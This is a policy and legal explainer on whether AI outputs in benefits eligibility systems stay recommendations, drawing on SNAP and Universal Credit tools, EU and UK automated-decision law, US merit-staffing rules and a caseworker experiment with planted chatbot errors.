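# Keeping AI outputs as recommendations, not decisions, in government benefits and eligibility systems

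## Where AI enters a benefits decision and why its output is called a recommendation

Governments decide who receives food aid, unemployment insurance, health cover and similar benefits by comparing a person's circumstances with eligibility rules. A decision, which US programmes also call a determination, is the act that grants, denies, changes or ends a benefit. Agencies have long used ordinary software to keep records and do the arithmetic. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that finds patterns in past cases, reads documents or writes text. It can pick out a claim for checking, estimate the chance that a payment is wrong or draft a ruling.

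Agencies that adopt AI tools usually say that a human official makes every decision. By this account, the AI's output is a recommendation, meaning it has no effect on a claim until an official adopts it. Whether this is true may vary between systems. Checking it requires finding where in the process the output reaches a person and what that person can do with it.

### One claim, from application to appeal

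Suppose a mother of two in the United States loses half her hours at work and applies to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food aid once known as food stamps. States run SNAP, and the Food and Nutrition Service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees them. Its memo to the states, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), lists automation they already use at almost every stage of a case.

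When someone applies for benefits, a chatbot may answer their questions, as in Kentucky and Ohio. In New Mexico, a bot registers the application if the eligibility system already has a record of the applicant; otherwise, an employee registers it. The memo distinguishes bots like New Mexico's, which follow fixed rules, from AI.

Next, the agency checks her documents. When she sends in pay stubs, optical character recognition (software that turns an image of a page into text) may read the figures from them. Michigan enters pay stub data this way, and a person then verifies it, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). For some renewals in Georgia, a bot fills in the case record and flags mismatches with the state's existing data. An employee then reviews the case and recertifies the household.

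The decision belongs to a caseworker, here meaning a state employee with the power to decide claims. The newest AI tools are used before and after that decision. Some check a case just before the state pays, and others recheck cases already being paid and rank them for further review.

The state then sends a notice with the outcome and, if it denies her benefits, the reason. Automation sometimes does more than advise at this stage. In Texas, a bot compares SNAP records with death records. When it finds a perfect match for a one-person household, it updates the case, which triggers a notice of adverse action. The memo mentions no caseworker between the match and the notice. The output takes effect without anyone adopting it, so it is not a recommendation.

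A person who disagrees with a benefits decision can ask for reconsideration, a hearing or a court's review. AI is used in appeals too. Nevada's unemployment agency, for example, contracted for a tool to help with its appeal rulings. Tools used at earlier stages also become evidence in appeals. In a memo, the Food and Nutrition Service tells states to get its approval before they use machine learning, or any logic that flags a case for more review than standard processing requires. In its request, a state has to summarise how it will audit the technology's individual actions in support of an appeal. The memo is guidance and doesn't have the force of law on its own.

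### What the caseworker receives

AI output reaches a caseworker in five main forms. The examples below are invented, for the same applicant.

| Output | What the caseworker sees | What the caseworker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flag for extra checks | "Reported wages do not match the employer's record" | Find out which figure is right |
| Risk score | 0.83, or a place near the top of a list | Find out whether anything is wrong, and what |
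| Suggested answer to a rule question | "Wages of a 17-year-old at school do not count" | Check the rule and whether it fits this household |
| Drafted ruling | A refusal with findings and reasons already written | Go back to the evidence behind each finding |
| Calculated amount | $530 a month | Check the figures that went in |

Flags, risk scores and drafted rulings differ a good deal in how much work it takes to disagree with them. A flag identifies a specific discrepancy, so the caseworker can call the employer and settle it. A risk score alone doesn't identify a specific problem, so a caseworker who goes through the file and finds no error cannot tell whether the score was wrong or they missed something. A caseworker can accept a drafted ruling by signing it, but has to write another ruling to disagree.

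Calculated amounts are the easiest recommendations to overlook, because few people think of arithmetic as advice. If the applicant earns $412 a week but the scanner reads $472, the caseworker sees and approves a total based on the wrong income. SNAP counts 4.3 weeks to the month, takes 20 percent off earnings and reduces the benefit by 30 percent of what remains, so the error costs her about $62 a month, before any effect on her deduction for housing costs.

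### What an agency promises when it uses the word

When an agency calls an AI output a recommendation, it promises that a person will make the decision and can reject the output, and that someone is accountable for the result.

Responsibility for an eligibility decision made with AI is not fully settled. A spokesperson for Michigan's health department told the news site Proof News that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision," as quoted in Suzanne Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit claimants, told Michigan Advance that agency officials must be accountable and cannot blame the vendor or the AI for errors. The two positions are compatible, but the first emphasizes the specialist and the second emphasizes agency officials. If the specialist alone is responsible, the managers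 who chose the tool and set the caseload are not held accountable.

AI output in benefits systems is called a recommendation partly for legal reasons. Federal law requires states to use employees hired under a merit system (roughly, civil servants) for SNAP certification, which includes determining eligibility and benefit levels, according to guidance from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service (FNS). A state would have trouble complying with that rule if its software determined eligibility, but software that only makes recommendations avoids the problem, at least on paper. The rule is somewhat flexible, since FNS has invited states to propose demonstration projects with non-merit staff. In some jurisdictions, the distinction between recommending and deciding also determines which legal protections a claimant has.

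Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information shows that it is wrong, makes the promise harder to keep. Suppose a tool flags the mother's wages because an employer database still lists her old hours, but her latest pay stub, further into the file, shows that her hours were cut. A caseworker who denies the claim because of the flag has shown automation bias, as has one who passes a case with an obvious mistake because the tool didn't flag it.

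To keep the promise, an agency needs meaningful human review, in which someone with the authority, information, skill and time to change the outcome weighs the case before the outcome takes effect. A reviewer can lack any one of these but have the rest. A specialist with full authority but only four minutes per file will mostly agree with the AI's recommendation, and one who sees a flag without the grounds for it has little to weigh.

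### The American tools

Michigan's tool is the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA. According to Blake, it combines AI with rules-based indicators to find possible errors before the state approves a SNAP case. It runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI models. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that MiCARA lets the department check cases before money goes out and direct staff to the most likely errors.

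Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports Knezek as saying that the department did 17,500 of these reads in three months, and that the tool caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors in about 1,500 reads, or roughly $100 a read. Blake attributes the $150,000 to all 17,500 reads, which would bring the average under $9. Both accounts describe only potential errors, and officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly.

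Knezek also said that the tool targets the cases "most likely for fraud". That does not fit a press document in which the State of Michigan (2025) attributes payment errors largely to unintentional mistakes by clients and staff and says they do not indicate fraud. The difference matters for review because a caseworker who takes a flag as a sign of fraud will judge a missing pay stub more harshly than one who takes it as a sign of a mistake. Michigan's MiDAS system has already wrongly accused some 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

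People outside the department know little about how its staff work with MiCARA. In its letter and records request, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the ACLU of Michigan asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output, which procedures govern their review of flags, how many of the cases end in denial, and whether the state had sought federal approval. Even if outsiders accept that a specialist signs every decision, they can't tell without those records how much of the decision the specialist makes.

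Nevada reviews determinations that its staff have already made. The state has spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that scores the determinations every month for likelihood of error. Staff can then rank cases by that likelihood and by the money at stake. According to Knezek's testimony, the largest dollar errors come from larger households, so ranking by money will tend to move those households up the list.

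SAS reports that Nevada caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months of results. It gives no figure for underpayments, or for cases that staff opened and found correct. Nevada has said the system has caused no erroneous denials or delays. The state's wider effort includes a $2.1 million contract for two services that flag anomalies in what residents report and track their income and working hours, respectively, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will pay $19M more for SNAP this year*. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same SAS product and expects to have it fully running by early 2027.

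Florida has the money but less of a system in place. Garcia, in *Florida may hire an AI vendor*, traces the $4 million to an earmark that Republican legislative leaders added just before finalising the state budget. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers challenged the plan in August 2026. Seven members of Congress called the technology "relatively unproven".

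Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), an interview with Rebecca Plevin, who wrote the Proof News report, describes the state systems as untested. In Axios's *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), advocates say they see little evidence of safeguards. States did have a precedent for testing in an earlier USDA Food and Nutrition Service study, which examined SNAP risk tools in Rhode Island, Utah, Virginia and Wisconsin, including their effect on error rates.

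### The British test

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks claims through Targeted Case Reviews. These may find that a claimant is getting too much or too little, or that there may be fraud, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department is testing an AI model to help choose which claims to review. The department says staff will make all decisions, according to the same article.

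A month earlier an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, what proportion were upheld and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The written answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of those figures but stated that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true because the answer rules out only direct referral. A model can still select a claim for a person to review, and that person can then refer it.

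Being selected for review affects claimants before anyone decides about their award, because they have to go through the review. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) found that 20 percent of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, fewer than the department expected. A better selection model would spare some of the people whose claims were correct, which is a good reason to test one. It could also send reviews disproportionately to certain groups, and researchers have warned of disadvantages for some claimants. The stakes are growing as the reviews expand. According to a UK Parliament transcript, officials told the Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that they had funding to continue the reviews for another year and extend them further into Pension Credit.

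DWP has used a flagging model before, on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. According to a letter to MPs quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, staff reviewed and rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high-risk, saving less than £5 million over three years. The 7,000 includes only the flags that staff upheld. Calculating the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, would also require the number of flagged requests that staff reviewed and paid.

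### Why US states are buying now

The federal government has until now paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Starting in October 2027, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 will require most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of that cost. Blake gives the national rate for fiscal year 2025 as 10.62 percent and cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 35 states could owe a share based on that year's figures.

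The software costs little compared with these bills. Nevada's payment error rate is about 6.5 percent, half a point over the threshold, and the state faces roughly $50 million a year as a result. Michigan's rate rose from 9.53 percent in 2024 to 9.89 percent in 2025, just short of the 10 percent mark above which the top share applies. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* puts the possible cost at $300 million. The State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)* warns that the expense could strain the state's ability to sustain food assistance.

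The Nevada Independent reports that states may use their 2025 or 2026 error rate for the first bill. Both fiscal years are over, so a tool introduced in 2027 can only help with later bills. Congress also delayed the charge by up to two years for states with particularly high error rates. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* criticises this delay as unfair to states with lower error rates.

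More important for the caseworker's "no", the payment error rate leaves out wrongful denials. The State of Michigan defines it as a measure of accuracy for participating households that counts both overpayments and underpayments, and a family the state has turned away is not participating. Wrongly rejecting an applicant is therefore not an error under the new law, according to Brookings, as reported by Michigan Advance. A separate measure covers wrongful denials, according to a finance writer whom Blake quotes, but the cost share depends on the payment error rate.

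This can reward a state for refusing doubtful applications, even when most of the money would have gone to people entitled to it. Suppose a state pays out $100 million, $7 million of it in error. Its error rate is 7 percent, so it owes a share. If it refuses a group of doubtful applications that would have drawn $10 million, $2 million of it in error, it pays out $90 million with $5 million in error. Its rate falls to 5.6 percent, below the threshold, but the rate doesn't count the $8 million withheld from people who were entitled to it.

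Among households it pays, a state gains as much by correcting an underpayment as by correcting an overpayment of the same size, and SAS says its product will help eligible families get the full amount. The incentive to refuse arises when the state decides whether to grant or deny benefits, which is where MiCARA operates. The ACLU of Michigan argues that states will err on the side of denial. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities objects more broadly in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* that a programme can be technically accurate and still fail to reach the people who need it. Savings figures cannot show whether caseworkers are responding to the incentive to refuse, because a prevented overpayment and a wrongly refused family both appear in the accounts as money the state did not spend.

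## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

A court or regulator can find that an AI output was the decision even if the agency called it a recommendation. In European and British law, this depends on how much the official contributes, while in American benefits law it depends more on which tasks civil servants have to do themselves.

Neiling's *Entscheidungsunterstützung* ("Decision Support", 2026), a set of German slides, gives the usual distinction between automated decision-making and decision support. In automated decision-making, the system largely determines the outcome. In decision support, the system prepares information and proposes options, a person decides, and the EU's rule on automated decisions does not usually apply. Neiling describes this person as a qualified official who examines the individual case thoroughly and thinks the proposals over, so an agency that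 skips the examination is not doing decision support in this sense, even if it uses the name.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect.

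### The credit score that counted as a decision

The leading case on Article 22 began when a lender refused a loan to a German consumer, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit-scoring company. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score, which Nathan Genicot's Verfassungsblog commentary *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) gives as 85.96 percent, and outlined its method. It refused to disclose what went into the score or how much each element counted, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, and benefits agencies say much the same about their AI tools.

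The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

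The court reached this conclusion by applying the three conditions in Article 22. The article applies only if something counts as a decision, automated processing alone produced it, and it affects the person legally or about as seriously. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the applicant's score is too low. The court therefore concluded that the score played a determining role and that producing it was itself a decision.

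The CJEU looked for human involvement in producing the score and found none. It considered the role of bank staff only through the results of applications, which nearly always followed the score, and did not examine how carefully staff considered each one.

SCHUFA argued, in effect, that a score is only preparatory and that the bank alone decides. The court considered what this would mean for someone in OQ's position. The GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank decides, SCHUFA can refuse to give that information because it has made no decision, and the bank cannot give it because it generally does not have it. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would use this division of roles to get around Article 22.

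The judgment did not outlaw scoring. Article 22 allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. A law that authorises such decisions must include safeguards, which the CJEU reads as including at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the result.

Regulators have since enforced Article 22. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without their consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

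### From a bank to a benefits office

Genicot expects the ruling to apply whenever one body, private or public, produces a score or profile and another uses it. That would include a fraud score that a central agency computes and a local benefits office acts on. Article 22 isn't limited to contracts, so it can apply to benefits as well as loans.

The judgment is harder to apply to an agency that runs its own tool. The CJEU based its argument about the gap in protection on a case with three parties, but here there are only two. The claimant has one body to ask, and that body cannot say that someone else made the decision. The remaining question is whether the official did enough to stop the decision from being solely automated. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review" (quoted in Rijo). But if the agency bought the tool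 from a vendor that keeps its workings secret, the claimant is back in OQ's position, because the agency cannot explain a score it does not understand.

The CJEU also put no number on "draws strongly". Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but it is unclear whether refusal in 80 percent would be. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. If a tool is right about 95 claims in 100, a diligent official will agree with it about 95 times in 100, so the rate alone won't distinguish that official from one who accepts recommendations without checking them.

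Genicot raises the related difficulty that whether a score is a decision seems to depend on what its user does with it. The same score could be a decision at one bank and one factor among several at another. Yet the company that produces the score must give people information before it processes their data, when it may not know how anyone will use the result. In a benefits system, two offices could receive identical scores from the same tool, but only an office that followed them without much thought would be making automated decisions.

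Even if Article 22 applies, a public agency may have an option that a bank lacks, because a legislature can authorise the automated decision. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as purposes for which a legislature might do so. An agency whose recommendations are found to count as decisions would then need such a law and its safeguards, but would not necessarily have to switch the system off.

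Austrian courts have dealt with these questions in a case much closer to the work of a benefits office. The country's public employment service, the AMS, built a tool that assesses jobseekers' prospects in the labour market and, according to Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), sorts them into categories. The data protection authority ruled against the tool in August 2020. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court ruled on the authority's appeal in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), overturning a lower court's judgment and calling for a fresh legal review.

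The lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, found in September 2025 that the tool complied with the GDPR because advisers kept full authority over decisions, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025). PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes arrangements that supported this view: advisers had to explain their reasoning to jobseekers in mandatory consultations and document any disagreement about the assessment, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

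Under the Austrian ruling, agencies can argue that their use of a score complies with Article 22 if an official has real authority over the decision. But none of the arrangements just described measures how often advisers departed from the score. The SCHUFA ruling depended on what banks did with low scores, so a claimant with figures showing that officials almost never disagree with a score would have good reason to ask a court to consider them. The AMS gained little from winning. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that it had to delete the tool's data in 2020 and that the project has been scrapped.

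### The British test since February 2026

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling.

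British law used to prohibit such decisions, with a few exceptions. It now generally allows them if the agency tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

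A British agency therefore gains somewhat less than an EU agency from calling an output a recommendation. The label matters more when a decision draws on sensitive data such as health records, as disability benefit decisions do. Article 22B still prohibits solely automated decisions of this kind unless the person explicitly consents, or unless the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is either required or authorised by law or necessary for a contract.

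The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A benefits office can't rely on an opportunity that its staff never use. However, Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, which Parliament has to approve, specifying cases that do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to declare a quick sign-off sufficient or insufficient.

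The ICO set out its reading of the new articles in March 2026, in draft guidance titled *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ADM stands for automated decision-making. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
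- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement. The review also has to come before the agency applies the decision, so a later appeal cannot turn an automated denial into a human one. Neither someone who designed the system nor an employee who only enters the data counts as the human in the process. The agency should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

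These criteria are demanding, but none of them covers how long a review should take, so a hurried specialist might still formally meet most of them. The ICO does say that its list isn't exhaustive and that involvement has to be active and "not just a token gesture".

The draft gives an example that resembles a benefits flag. A clocking-in system reports that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager's review counts as meaningful involvement. In another example, a social security system makes a solely automated decision when it uses profiling to work out whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay.

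Much benefits software falls between these examples because it applies fixed rules without profiling anyone. The ICO says a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human is not making a decision of its own, and compares this to a business that has chosen in advance which payment cards to accept. By that reasoning, the Texas bot that acts on a match with death records might fall outside these articles if it operated in Britain. A claimant would then have to rely on ordinary appeal rights.

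Human review still matters legally when a system falls outside the articles. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, explains that review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and that wider data protection law and public-sector rules often require it as a separate duty. An official who keeps a system out of the automated category may still have to show that the review was timely and competent.

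In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO observes that many organisations class their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", since the legal definition of automated decision-making covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO infers that few systems meet this definition because many "retain a level of human involvement". That inference is generous, because the organisations are classifying themselves and the human involvement they report may not be meaningful.

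In a government survey that the ICO cites, 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, but only 67 percent reported significant checking. According to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), the ICO's own research on recruitment found that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions, and that several did not realise or acknowledge it. Employers are not benefits agencies, but both have the same incentive to call a decision a recommendation.

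In mid-November 2026, neither the ICO's guidance nor the statutory code that will follow it was final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft guidance on 29 May, and Arnold & Porter expected the final text that summer. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the regulator still described the guidance as forthcoming. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require it to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which will carry more legal weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account. Arnold & Porter expect the code in 2027. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator was still collecting evidence for the code in the autumn. For now, an agency has a binding statute, a draft that shows how the regulator interprets the statute, and older guidance on an article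 that no longer exists.

### The EU AI Act covers recommendations too

The EU's AI Act of 2024 depends less on the distinction between recommending and deciding. It classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Most recommendation tools evaluate eligibility. An agency using such a system has to inform the people concerned, whether the system makes the decision or only assists in it.

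The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer and the agency. The developer has to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The agency has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Even if the developer meets its duties, oversight could still fail if nobody at the agency has time to override the system.

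The argument that an output is only preparatory can sometimes succeed here. A system in one of the listed areas can avoid being classed as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. But a system that profiles people never qualifies for this exception. A tool that converts documents into text might therefore qualify, while one that scores claimants would not.

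These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An agency should take its deadline from the Act as currently amended, but can reasonably start on staffing and training before then, because Article 22 of the GDPR already makes a token review risky.

### American rules about who does the work

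The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but its benefits programmes have merit staffing, a rule that reserves certain work for civil servants and now also constrains the use of computers. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, trace the rule to the 1930s, when unemployment payments ran weeks late and states filled offices through political patronage. In 1939 Congress made merit-based personnel standards a condition for the states, to get competent staff and keep them through changes of government.

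In unemployment insurance, the requirement originally covered staff across the board. The Department of Labor later narrowed it to tasks that are "inherently governmental", a term from federal contracting policy for work that only government personnel may do. In January 2021 the department listed four of them:

- advising a claimant about eligibility
- analysing facts "so as to actually make a determination"
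- making the determination
- directly supervising the people who do any of this

It also barred states from using automated systems to determine overpayments or fraud. States have more flexibility over routine processing, maintaining computer systems, and data entry that requires no discretion.

The item about analysing facts is the difficult one for AI tools. Suppose a man claims unemployment benefit and says he was dismissed, but his former employer says he quit. A tool reads both statements and the attached emails, finds that he quit, and passes this finding to a caseworker, who denies the claim. A civil servant has made the determination, as the guidance requires, but if the caseworker read only the finding, the software analysed the facts. Ho and colleagues conclude that tools that help adjudicators by analysing cases could violate the guidance, even though a person still makes the decision.

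If the caseworker opens the file, a state could plausibly reply that the caseworker analyses the facts by considering the tool's summary along with everything else in the file.

A 2012 handbook from the same department is more permissive. It acknowledges that some states issue determinations on limited issues, such as whether a claimant is available for work, directly from the claimant's answers and without an adjudicator. It accepts this as long as the facts lead to only one conclusion. Ho and colleagues think that condition would be very difficult to enforce. One reason is that someone has to assess the facts to know whether they are clear enough to skip the adjudicator.

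SNAP's rule is narrower, since it reserves only certification and certification interviews for merit workers. A study commissioned by the Food and Nutrition Service interpreted this to mean that a merit worker must make the final decision on every case, although the regulation does not use the words "final decision". Bots may "stage the case" for the worker but may not authorise, deny or change benefits. The service's summary of the study adds that workers will have as many tasks as before, though they may need less time for each. Saving time is a large part of the bots' appeal, but it takes away time that workers need for a meaningful review.

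The service's 2025 memo on advanced automation contains little about merit staffing. It relies mainly on a different rule, which requires states to report major changes in how they run SNAP, including substantially greater reliance on automation for work that merit staff used to do. As Ho and colleagues point out, this rule requires reporting but does not limit what a state may automate. Under a 2013 federal rule for Medicaid, the public health coverage program for people with low incomes, determining eligibility is an inherently governmental function that government agencies must perform.

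States have had to follow this contradictory guidance while meeting federal deadlines. During the pandemic, claims in some states rose to as much as 33 times their normal level, and many states moved quickly without being certain they complied with merit staffing rules. Ho and colleagues want agencies to evaluate their AI tools as a matter of due process, partly because the staffing rules are a poor guide to whether a tool is safe.

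Merit staffing was designed to exclude patronage appointees and, later, contractors. It governs who must do the work much more than how thoroughly they must do it. A state can therefore comply with the literal rule on who determines eligibility even if its civil servants sign determinations without reading them, which would fall well short of what the CJEU or the ICO would accept.

### Five questions for classifying an output

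An auditor can combine these rules into a test made up of questions asked in order. No court or regulator has adopted this test, and it is stricter than some of the laws it draws on. If the answer to any of the first four questions makes the output a decision, the auditor can stop there, except that in the United States the fifth question always needs an answer.

1. **Does the output change anything for the claimant before an official considers it?** If it does, it is already a decision.
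2. **Can the official reach a different outcome?** Without the authority, information and training to do so, the official adds nothing to the output, and it should count as a decision.
3. **Does the official weigh the evidence in every case, and do the records show it?** If the agency has only signatures or spot checks, it should treat the output as a decision.
4. **Does the outcome nearly always follow the output?** If so, the output should count as a decision unless the records show that officials reached the same results from the evidence. When a separate body produces the score, SCHUFA may apply even then.
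5. **Did the AI do work that the law reserves for civil servants?** If so, the state may be breaking the staffing rules even when an official makes the decision.

The first example is a flag that an applicant's reported wages do not match her employer's record. If her claim proceeds as normal while a caseworker phones the employer, the flag is a recommendation. Nothing has changed for her, and the caseworker can settle the discrepancy and note what the employer said. Many such flags will turn out to have innocent explanations, so the outcome does not simply follow the flag, and comparing two figures is close to the routine processing that US guidance treats flexibly. If the system holds back her payment until someone clears the flag, the flag itself has affected her, which reverses the answer to the first question, however careful the caseworker is afterwards.

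Suppose a tool scores claims for the risk of error, and officials refuse 97 of every 100 that score above 0.8. No refusal takes effect without an official, and the officials have full authority. If they see only the score, the test may stop at the second question, because they lack the information to disagree with the score. If they also see the grounds for it, the problem is the fourth question. The pattern closely resembles the one in SCHUFA, and in Britain the reliance on profiling would count against the agency. The agency could still defend itself with case notes showing which document or statement led to each refusal, but notes that only repeat the score would make its position worse.

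A software-drafted denial that an official signs after two minutes passes the first question because it has no effect until signed. It may also pass the second if the official has the file and is free to rewrite the draft. It fails the third because two minutes is long enough to read a short ruling but not to check its findings against pay stubs and an employer's statement, so the official has approved the wording without weighing the case. In an American unemployment claim, it also raises a problem under the fifth question because the software, rather than the civil servant, analysed the facts.

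## What caseworkers do with right and wrong suggestions in experiments

Law and agency policy assume that a person who reviews an AI's output will notice when it is wrong. Agency records seldom show whether this happens, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong until someone reworks the cases. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers they already know, planting errors among the suggestions, and counting how many of those errors people correct.

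### A food aid test with planted errors

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The caseworkers advise claimants and help them apply for SNAP and many other programmes, but do not decide claims. They had about four years of experience on average.

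Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. The researchers based the questions on errors that federal quality control data show state agencies making, and two SNAP auditors confirmed each answer. They deliberately made the test hard. Someone guessing would have scored 20 to 25 percent.

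Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, answered the questions without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had collected answers from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and kept the most helpful correct answer to each question and, where there was one, the most plausible incorrect answer. They then chose how many of each caseworker's 45 suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 percent. Because they set the accuracy, the findings don't depend on how accurate GPT-4o was.

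Caseworkers did better with better chatbots. The chatbot averages in this table follow from the number of caseworkers at each accuracy level.

| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Chatbot's average accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low quality (53–73% right) | 26 | about 63% | 57.1% |
| Medium quality (80–93% right) | 17 | about 87% | 73.2% |
| High quality (96–100% right) | 51 | about 98% | 76.3% |

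Even the low-quality chatbots helped on average, but that average combines questions where the chatbot was right with questions where it misled people. To separate the two, the researchers looked at the 35 questions for which they had a wrong suggestion to show. These were harder than the rest, so caseworkers working alone got only 38 percent of them right.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
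|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The last column is in effect a catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct. It was 18.5 percent overall. (The paper's text puts the average harm from a wrong suggestion at 18 points, while its figure and regression tables put it at about 20.)

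The results on easy questions are the most worrying for anyone who relies on human review. Caseworkers answered three in four of these questions correctly on their own, but fewer than one in three when the chatbot's suggestion was wrong. So in at least 45 cases out of 100, a wrong suggestion led to a wrong answer where the caseworker would otherwise have been right. On hard questions, accuracy fell by only nine points, because caseworkers knew few of the answers to begin with.

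Caseworkers did even worse when the answer depended on the client's circumstances, as with the medical travel question. They got about 7 percent of these questions right after a wrong suggestion, compared with 33 percent on their own. The figures are rough because each test had only four such questions, but questions like these are common in eligibility work.

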